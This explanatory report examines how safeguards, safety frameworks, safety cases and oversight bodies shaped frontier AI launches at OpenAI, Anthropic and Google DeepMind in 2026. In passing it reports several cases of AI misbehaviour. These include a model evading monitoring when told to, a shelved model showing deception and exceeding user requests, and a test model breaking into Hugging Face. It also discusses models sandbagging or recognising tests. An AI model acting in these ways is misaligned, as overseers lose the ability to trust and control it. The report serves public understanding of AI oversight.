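# How safeguards shape the launch of frontier AI models

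## What does it mean for safeguards to constrain a launch?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable yet built. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT series, build some of the strongest. A single model can write software, interpret a financial chart and help design a protein. Much of that skill is dual-use. For example, a model that can find flaws in a program could help an engineer repair them or a criminal exploit them. Companies therefore release these models with safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance that someone misuses a model or that the model acts harmfully on its own. In 2026, safeguards affected when several frontier models came out, who could use them and which questions they would answer.

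The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. The copy in AGORA, a policy archive, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model can therefore leave this category without changing, once others have overtaken it.

### From training to general release

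A model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values called weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting what comes next. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The pretrained model has learned a lot but does not reliably follow instructions.

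Post-training is the further training that makes a pretrained model usable. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which people or other AI systems grade the model's answers and its attempts at tasks, and the developer adjusts the weights to make highly graded behaviour more common. Gains in capability increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, so a developer who tested a model only before post-training could miss abilities it gained later.

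Safety work begins during training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, credits part of Astra's improved alignment (its tendency to act as its developers and users intend) to changes in the pretraining data and in the grading. Testing also starts before training ends. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, surveyed twelve companies' policies and found that nine set out when or how often the company must test for dangerous abilities, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment. Seven commit the company to drawing out everything the model can do, because a test that misses abilities would make the model look safer than it is.

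The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model, for instance to write code. The model may already be running commands on real systems before any customer has it. Astra had to pass what OpenAI calls a blocking alignment evaluation before staff could use it. OpenAI also said, in a news story that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted, that it was monitoring every agentic use of Astra, "including training and evaluation". Agentic use means the model carries out a task over many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

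Companies often release a new model in two steps, first in a limited release to users they choose, then in a general release to the public or to any paying customer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went first to selected organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic took about two months to move from limited to general release. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group in April 2026 and launched Claude Fable 5, the first model of that class for general use, on June 9 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

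Checks continue after general release. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers have it use tools. Anthropic announced in its launch post for Fable 5 that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many separate requests.

### What the safeguards are for

Safeguards have three purposes: to stop people from misusing the model, to stop the model from acting without authorisation, and to protect its weights from theft. A company can do well at one of these and badly at another.

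Misuse occurs when a user wants something harmful and the model does what they ask. Anthropic's main concern about misuse is "uplift", which is help towards serious harm that the attacker could not have found elsewhere, for example with a search engine. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also add misuse classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag requests or answers that may be dangerous.

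A model can take unauthorised actions even when the user means no harm. For example, a user might ask a model to tidy a database, and several steps in, the model might delete records it had no permission to touch or switch off a control that blocked it. A misuse classifier would let the request through because it is harmless. Developers instead rely on training the model to stay within its instructions, limiting what it can access, and monitoring what it does. OpenAI's extra safety work on Astra covered both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

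OpenAI reported that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But fewer flags are good evidence of better conduct only if the monitor catches the bad behaviour, and OpenAI also found that Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when testers instructed it to.

Theft of a model's weights can undo its other protections. The weights are computer files, and a thief who copies them can run the model on other machines without any classifier and retrain it to stop refusing. This danger starts with the first capable checkpoint, long before anyone plans a launch, so OpenAI's measures for Astra included encrypting checkpoints and isolating the systems that hold them. METR surveyed twelve policies and found weight security in eleven and safeguards on deployment in all twelve.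 A competitor can also copy part of a model's ability without touching the weights, by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, which developers call distillation. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request as part of a distillation attempt, a weaker model answers it.

Developers expect individual safeguards to fail sometimes, so they combine measures in training, at deployment and in later monitoring to limit the damage from any one failure. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on risk management, describes this strategy as "defence-in-depth". The risk that remains with all of these measures in place, called the residual risk, is what matters for a launch.

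### A price on risk, or a limit

When deciding whether to launch a model, a company can treat residual risk as part of a trade-off, in which enough commercial value outweighs the risk. It can instead treat residual risk as a constraint, setting a limit and refusing any launch that exceeds it, whatever the launch would earn.

Let *V* be the value of a launch plan, *R* its residual risk, *c* the weight the company gives each unit of risk, and *L* the limit on residual risk. A company that trades risk against value picks the plan with the highest *V* − *cR*, while a company under a constraint picks the plan with the highest *V* among those where *R* ≤ *L*, and launches nothing if no plan qualifies.

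A hypothetical company has three ways to launch a new model. It estimates that a severe incident would cause $30 billion in damage, so each 1-in-1,000 chance of one adds $30 million to its expected costs.

| Launch plan | Revenue | Chance of a severe incident | Expected damage | Revenue minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, light filters | $900 million | 8 in 1,000 | $240 million | $660 million |
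| Everyone, strict filters | $700 million | 3 in 1,000 | $90 million | $610 million |
| Vetted users only | $200 million | 1 in 1,000 | $30 million | $170 million |

If the company decides by weighing trade-offs, it launches with light filters, which come out $50 million ahead. If it instead has a limit of 4 in 1,000, it can't use light filters. It then launches with strict filters, the more lucrative of the two remaining plans, and gives up $200 million in revenue.

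A more cautious trade-off can lead to the same launch as the constraint. If the company puts the damage at $50 billion, strict filters are worth $550 million and light filters $500 million. But with the other figures unchanged, light filters win again once their revenue passes $950 million, whereas the constraint forbids them at any revenue. So an outsider cannot tell from a single careful launch which rule the company used. The informative cases are those where exceeding the limit would earn the company far more money.

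When safeguards constrain a launch, the company can still choose freely among the plans that meet the safety limits, including on commercial grounds, and it can trade other things against each other. Anthropic described the Fable 5 launch in roughly these terms, saying its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". On that account, Anthropic held safety fixed and accepted less convenience for users in order to launch sooner. The limits apply only to severe harms, and companies still ordinarily weigh trade-offs when deciding about lesser problems such as a wrong date or a needless refusal.

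The companies that signed the Seoul commitments accepted a constraint, at least on paper. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In AGORA's copy of the commitments, they agree to develop and deploy further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no mitigation can keep risks below the thresholds, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all.

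In 2023 METR introduced the idea of a published safety framework, a company policy that sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards, and the first company tried one that September. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had promised to publish frameworks by the next AI summit, in France. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements* counted twelve published frameworks in its March 2025 edition and the same twelve in its December edition. Between the two editions, the number with conditions for halting deployment rose from eight to nine, and the number with conditions for halting development rose from seven to eight. Not every signatory kept the promise. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit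 that campaigns on AI risk, was still urging two of the original sixteen, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), to publish a full framework.

No framework works as cleanly as the invented example. METR noted in March 2025 that nobody agrees on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk. OpenAI's framework, in the passages that METR quotes, calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so someone must judge what is sufficient. Companies instead rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Companies can also change their limits. Under the Seoul text, signatories can change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. A company that raises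 its limit whenever a valuable model exceeds it is making a trade-off, even if its framework calls the rule something else.

### When the limit binds

A constraint binds when the company would have launched differently without it. It may never bind for a weak model, because even the most profitable launch stays under the limit. When it does bind, the team has five options, and companies used all five in 2026.

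- It can strengthen the safeguards until the launch it wanted falls within the limit. Anthropic spent the months after April improving its classifiers until it judged them robust enough for a general release.
- It can block whole topics, as Anthropic did when it had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5.
- It can restrict the users. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure.
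- It can delay. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
- It can cancel, as OpenAI did in September with Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Unlike the other measures, delay does not by itself make a model safer. It gives the developer time to apply one of the others. OpenAI used the delay of Astra to add testing and tighten security, and at release it still limited the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Anthropic also combined measures. It released Fable 5 to the public with its classifiers on, and gave vetted defenders the same underlying model, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. A binding limit can therefore split one launch into several, each with different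 users and a different residual risk.

Cancelling a launch gives up the most revenue and still leaves some of the risk in place. Outside customers cannot misuse a model they never get, but a thief could still steal the weights, and the model could still act without permission if staff keep using it. That last risk was close to the reason OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked of it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe internally as well as after a release.

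## What must a company show before it releases a frontier model?

A company cannot directly measure a model's residual risk before launch, because the public has not used the model yet and the worst harms, such as an engineered epidemic, are too rare to count. Companies instead break the problem into smaller questions they can answer with tests and argument: which harm they fear, how capable a model would have to be to help cause it, whether this model is that capable, and how much the safeguards reduce the danger.

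### From a named harm to a launch decision

The reasoning begins with a specific harm. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a harm in its framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The framework leaves out some real problems, such as persuasion, which OpenAI handles through limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI, April 2025).

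Next the company sets a capability threshold. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be a few hundred. Both thresholds describe abilities because testers can look for an ability before anyone is harmed.

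To find out what a model can do, testers have to remove its limits. A model that refuses every question about pathogens would fail a biology exam it could have passed, and the company would learn only that the refusals work. Testers therefore need a version that answers as well as it can, with good tools and many attempts. They can easily fall short of this by accident. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers collect many answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

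The results may put the model clearly above or below the threshold, or they may be inconclusive. If the model is above it, the company chooses safeguards, tries to break them, and judges the remaining risk. Anthropic went through these steps with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the assessment, reports that Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold because its specific advice could save even experts substantial time. The safeguards included misuse classifiers, controls on who could be exempt from them, payments to outsiders who found weaknesses, and protection of the model's weights. With these in place, Anthropic called the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

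So a company can release a model to customers even if the model is dangerous by the company's own definition. Anthropic also treats the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities, though it judged that the model fell short of CB-2. It reported this in its system card, the document a company publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards.

### Why "cannot rule out" matters

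The decision is hardest when tests don't settle whether a model needs extra safeguards. A company could release the model without them until someone proves it dangerous, or apply them until someone proves them unnecessary. Anthropic chose the second, more cautious rule in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

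Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 2.2, the version in force in May 2025, a model could launch with the standard safeguards, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. A model that had crossed a threshold could launch only if Anthropic had put the stronger ASL-3 safeguards in place. A model that might have crossed a threshold did not qualify for ASL-2, so in practice it also needed ASL-3.

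When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, adding classifiers aimed at weapons-related requests and tighter security around the model's weights.

Shortly before, on May 14, Anthropic had changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour) was more likely to lead to this than theft. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows that a company can change what a safeguard must achieve just before it needs that safeguard.

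A hypothetical calculation shows why it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the launch. Suppose the stronger safeguards cost $100 million, and releasing a model above the threshold without them would cause $20 billion in expected damage. Let *p* be the chance that the model is above the threshold. Then the safeguards are worth buying whenever

*p* × $20 billion > $100 million,

that is, whenever *p* is more than 1 in 200. The company would have to be over 99.5% sure that the model was below the threshold before it could sensibly leave them out. Few tests of dangerous ability justify that much confidence.

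OpenAI followed the same rule when it slowed work on Astra in August 2026. It announced its doubts on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, without waiting for a firm result. OpenAI had recently seen the risk of making a safeguard depend on an accurate estimate of a model's abilities, when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's new monitoring had not been running on that model because the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

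As models improve, the rule applies more often. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, known as saturation, the test can no longer show that the model is below the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, the kind of analysis it would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold.

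### The three frameworks compared

All three leading developers use this reasoning, but they divide up the dangers differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks: High, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier to follow, and Critical, for models that could open new routes. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model with High capability, and also during development if the model has Critical capability. OpenAI announced a revision of this framework in August 2026, but in September its *Path to Astra* still used the framework's Critical threshold to rate Astra.

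Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3 in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. The policy sets a threshold for each of four threats. For each one, it lists Anthropic's own plans and, separately, what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet those wider recommendations regardless of what its competitors do.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The new version adds an earlier stage called Tracked Capability Levels. Under the framework, when a model reaches one of these earlier levels, the company begins a proportionate assessment and adds safeguards.

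| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025), under revision | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Harms covered | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
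| Thresholds | High and Critical | One for each of the four threats | Tracked, then Critical Capability Levels |
| Before release | At High: misuse safeguards for biology, chemistry and hacking | For known weapons: at least ASL-3 protections. For novel weapons: the same, over a wider set of uses | At a Critical Capability Level: a safety case showing that the risks are manageable |
| During development | At High: security controls. At Critical: further safeguards | Monitoring of internal use; a published analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly more risk | At the AI research levels: a safety case for large-scale internal use as well |
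| Documents | Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports | Risk Reports every three to six months; system cards; a roadmap of safety goals | Risk assessments and safety cases |

The most obvious omission from Anthropic's four threats is hacking. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this odd, but grants the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic does act on the danger, as it did with Mythos Preview and Fable 5, but it has not published a threshold that outsiders could use to check its decisions. By contrast, OpenAI had defined Critical hacking ability 16 months before it had to decide whether Astra qualified.

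The frameworks also set out different levels of protection against theft. Security specialists often use a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels stop more capable attackers. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind has adopted Security Level 2+, which is RAND's second level with added defences against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Anthropic's recommendation to the industry is much stricter, at roughly level 4 for any developer whose model could help design novel weapons, but it is not a promise by Anthropic.

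Requirements during development are growing fastest. OpenAI's 2025 framework was vague about them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from that time, noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability. OpenAI supplied much of the detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning that involves tools, for any model at or above the level of its Sol models, and it wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research, because such use "can also pose risk" (Google DeepMind, 2025).

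Anthropic's policy also differs in requiring each Risk Report to estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. In that last step, Anthropic weighs risks against benefits rather than applying a fixed limit, but it must do so publicly.

### Safety cases

A threshold determines when a company needs safeguards, but not whether they are good enough. To show that they are, developers are borrowing the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that it covers a given context. A case for offering a model to vetted laboratories would not support offering it to everyone.

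The argument starts from a claim and works back to the premises that would make it true. In a short example for a biology safeguard, the claim is that releasing a certain model to the public will not make someone with basic scientific training significantly more likely to build a known biological weapon.

| Premise | Evidence for it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can reach the model only through the company's products. | Security tests; records of who has handled the weights | A thief copies the weights |
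| A biology filter checks every conversation on those products. | A count of conversations with and without the filter | Someone leaves a product or a group of users out |
| The filter catches most dangerous requests. | Tests on requests that experts have labelled | Attackers disguise their requests as ordinary research |
| Universal jailbreaks are rare and short-lived. | Red-teaming (attempts by testers to break the safeguard); payments for reported holes; repair times | An attacker finds one and keeps it secret |
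| The answers that slip through are too few to build a weapon. | Trials comparing people who have those answers with people who do not | An attacker pieces together answers from many accounts |

All five premises have to hold, and improving one does little if another is weak. Suppose an attacker who has not stolen the weights needs *n* separate answers, and the filter misses each dangerous request with probability *q*. Let *j* be the chance that the attacker has a universal jailbreak, and *u* the chance of finding a route with no filter on it. The chance of getting all the answers is

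*u* + (1 − *u*) × [*j* + (1 − *j*) × *qⁿ*].

If the filter misses one request in five and the attacker needs ten answers, the chance of getting all ten past the filter, *qⁿ*, is about 1 in 10 million, assuming one try at each answer and independent misses. But if the attacker also has a 1% chance of having a universal jailbreak, the total chance of success is about 1%, and halving the filter's miss rate barely changes it. Adding a 5% chance of an unfiltered route raises the total to about 6%. A company that published only its filter's catch rate would therefore leave out the two probabilities that account for nearly all the risk in this example.

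Developers recognise that both jailbreaks and disguised requests are problems. One of Anthropic's Risk Reports has a section on how available highly effective universal jailbreaks are and how well the company fixes them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like normal research, which is one reason Anthropic blocked biology so broadly on Fable 5.

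The weakest part of the safety argument turned out to be the assumption that the filter was on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that contractors had used its models without the biology filters for eleven months, in 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the gap was less dangerous than one open to every customer, but it still undermined the earlier argument. Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known weapons, though only to "low", according to a blogger's reading of the disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A count of unfiltered conversations would have revealed the problem, but red-teaming would not have, because it measures how well a filter works when it is running.

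Much of the appeal of safety cases is that listing the premises makes a gap like this easier to spot. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage companies to write and share them, and to consider using them to check compliance with future rules. OpenAI wants to apply them even before release. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI developers could yet match the rigour of aviation, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

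### Objections and replies

Critics often complain that the frameworks contain few numerical limits. Nuclear regulators can require the annual chance of a meltdown to stay below a stated figure, whereas AI companies promise "strong arguments" and rate risks with words. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but readers cannot tell from those words whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

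Anthropic replies that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It hopes that independent bodies will eventually judge the arguments. Its experience with its most numerical threshold partly supports this reply. Anthropic would consider AI research automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if automation had probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means fitting two years' progress into one, so if a measure of training scale and efficiency normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

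This threshold is precise, yet Anthropic had to redefine it in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. But the definition also lets a company automate much of its research without crossing the threshold. Zvi describes Anthropic's rules as "serious but not literal", which fits this case well. A numerical threshold helps only if the company measures the right thing and doesn't change the definition once its models get close.

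Critics also object that the developer designs the tests, grades them and profits from a good result. Even without cheating, a tired team with a launch date can stop looking for a dangerous ability a little early, and nobody outside would know. Companies respond partly by bringing in outsiders. METR tested Mythos 5 and agreed that it was well short of automating AI research. Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company, see a nearly complete Risk Report and can publish their criticisms.

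Yet Anthropic is required to commission such a review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one. Fable 5 did not meet the first condition. OpenAI's September guidelines require a team member inside the company to write a dissenting report on weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team must respond, according to the journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. This is an easy way to catch weak reasoning, but it will not help much if the dissenter shares the training team's blind spots or its interest in launching.

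A model may recognise a test, and this is the objection with the least satisfactory answer. If a model can tell a staged scenario from real work, it might behave well only when it suspects that someone is watching. It might also hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Better tests do not solve this, since a model could recognise those too. Anthropic cites this problem as a reason it cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its own standard on misalignment, and warns that capable models could one day tamper with the evidence used to assess them.

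Both companies are trying to rely less on how a model behaves when tested. Anthropic plans to examine models' internal workings as well as their answers, and to test its own auditing methods by attacking them. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether a model detects a test and changes its behaviour. Its framework lists sandbagging as a research topic but sets no thresholds for it. Until these methods are reliable, it is safer to rely on an argument that the model *could not* do serious harm, because its access is limited and it is monitored, than on an argument that it would not try to. But that argument fails if the company underestimates the model, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach.

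## Who has to agree to a release?

Someone has to read the test results and safety arguments and decide whether they are good enough. Many people at a frontier AI company contribute to that decision, but only a few can stop a launch, and fewer still can approve one. It helps to separate four powers that are easy to confuse:

- To advise is to recommend a course of action that others may reject.
- To block is to stop a launch, without being able to order one.
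- To decide is to choose whether the launch goes ahead and to accept the risk that remains.
- To oversee is to watch over the people who decide and, where the rules allow it, to overrule them.

Whether someone must approve a launch or only advise on it matters most when they don't respond, because the launch can go ahead without their advice but not without their approval.

### The teams behind a launch

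Companies publish little about how they assess each team's work, so the third column of this table is inferred from what each job involves.

| Group | What it contributes | What probably counts as success | Where it tends to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | The model, and knowledge of how it learned | A more capable model, on schedule | With security and safety staff who want to pause a training run |
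| Capability testing | Evidence of what the model can do | Finding dangerous abilities before outsiders do | With training and product staff, over time for more tests |
| Safeguards engineering | Classifiers and monitoring, with figures on how well they work | Stopping attacks while blocking few harmless requests | With product staff, over how strict a filter should be |
| Security | Protection for the weights and internal systems | No thefts or break-ins | With researchers, who lose easy access to models and tools |
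| Product | Knowledge of what customers need; the launch plan | Users, revenue and a launch on time | With safeguards staff, over refusals and delays |
| Legal and policy | Advice on laws, contracts and the company's public promises | No lawsuits, fines or broken commitments | With safety staff, over how much to publish; with product staff, over what to promise |
| Executives | The decision, and the money and staff to carry it out | The results of the whole company | With any team whose advice they reject |
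| Board | Oversight of the executives | Faithfulness to the company's mission, and usually its financial health | With executives, over delays and how much they tell the board |

A product manager who objects to a strict filter may be speaking for a hospital that cannot get its questions answered, so these conflicts do not always come from greed or carelessness. Still, commercial pressure is real. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work can require sacrifices across the business and may conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It publishes a roadmap of safety goals partly so that this work does not keep losing out to those priorities.

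Security measures delayed OpenAI's research in the summer of 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. On August 18, many training and testing runs for Astra had still not been moved to better-protected systems. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it moved safety and alignment work to those systems first.

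That month OpenAI also gave staff a limited power to pause training and testing. If its monitoring system detects that a model is probably crossing a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule does not let them stop a launch, though pausing a model's training may well delay one.

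It also matters which part of the company the testers work in. According to Goryachev (2026), citing a *Financial Times* report of August 17, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which was dedicated to testing for dangerous abilities, and divided its work among senior staff in other groups. Testers who work alongside the people building a model may learn about problems sooner, but they may also come under the same deadlines. Goryachev worries that a company can dismantle a team with one memo after taking years to build it.

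### OpenAI's chain of decision

Before a launch under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, testers send a report on the model's capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff. The group then either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a deeper study.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a report on the safeguards, which covers how the launch could lead to severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend the launch, request more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes. It sends its recommendation to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has chosen, who makes the final decision.

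The Safety Advisory Group only advises, and OpenAI stresses that its leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. The framework does not name the members, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an April 2025 article, although a company spokesperson identified the group's leader at the time.

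The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group. This power lets the people under the most commercial pressure set aside the advice of the people who studied the danger. Removing it would only partly solve this, because leaders could still replace the group's members a year later. Publishing the group's recommendations would also help. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major launch, but not what the group recommended, so outsiders might never learn that the leadership had overruled it. Employees, however, can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation.

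The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee in 2024, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee around the same time. Under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The *Preparedness Framework* lets the committee demand information and review decisions, which the board can reverse.

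#### The attorneys general's terms

The committee's powers became firmer when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change, but each agreed not to in return for commitments. Delaware's attorney general acts for the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity.

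The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most important terms for a launch:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require additional safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the framework's risk thresholds.
- On safety and security, the company's directors and the committee may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
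- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.

The committee can therefore block a release as well as oversee it, even if the model has passed every test in the framework and the chief executive has approved it. This power is also harder to remove than most internal rules. OpenAI's leadership could rewrite the Safety Advisory Group's role on its own, but it would have to notify California before weakening the committee, and disputes over the agreement go to a San Francisco court.

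The committee has used its power to delay models. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's direction, that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said it had also held up models many other times by requesting more information before its final review, and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that considers the reorganisation a major loss for the public, found this encouraging but noted that the public still lacks details of when and why the committee acted. So it is hard to judge how much the delays hurt OpenAI, or whether the committee would hold back a very valuable model for long.

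The group also points out that OpenAI has not published the contract behind the approval right. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether every major launch needs the committee's approval or only launches classed as a safety issue. If OpenAI decides which launches are safety issues, it could keep a launch away from the committee without overruling it.

Another concern is that largely the same people run the business and supervise it, since almost every director of the nonprofit also sits on the company's board. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, did not serve on the company's board. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that Kolter was still the only director who met this condition. OpenAI had meanwhile added two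 people to both boards, each of whom runs a prominent OpenAI customer. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has also worked on AI safety in government, is joining its board. He would count towards the requirement only if he stayed off the company's board.

The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff. The nonprofit may have staff it hasn't announced, but without staff, the committee depends on the company to tell it what is going wrong. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious behaviour to one of the company's tests on June 27, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. The committee was later due to oversee the investigation, too late to prevent the break-in.

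OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, mainly to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Under it, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and it records why it accepted the risk of each model it deploys. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. The document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for further detail on who makes deployment decisions, so the chief executive still has the final say within management.

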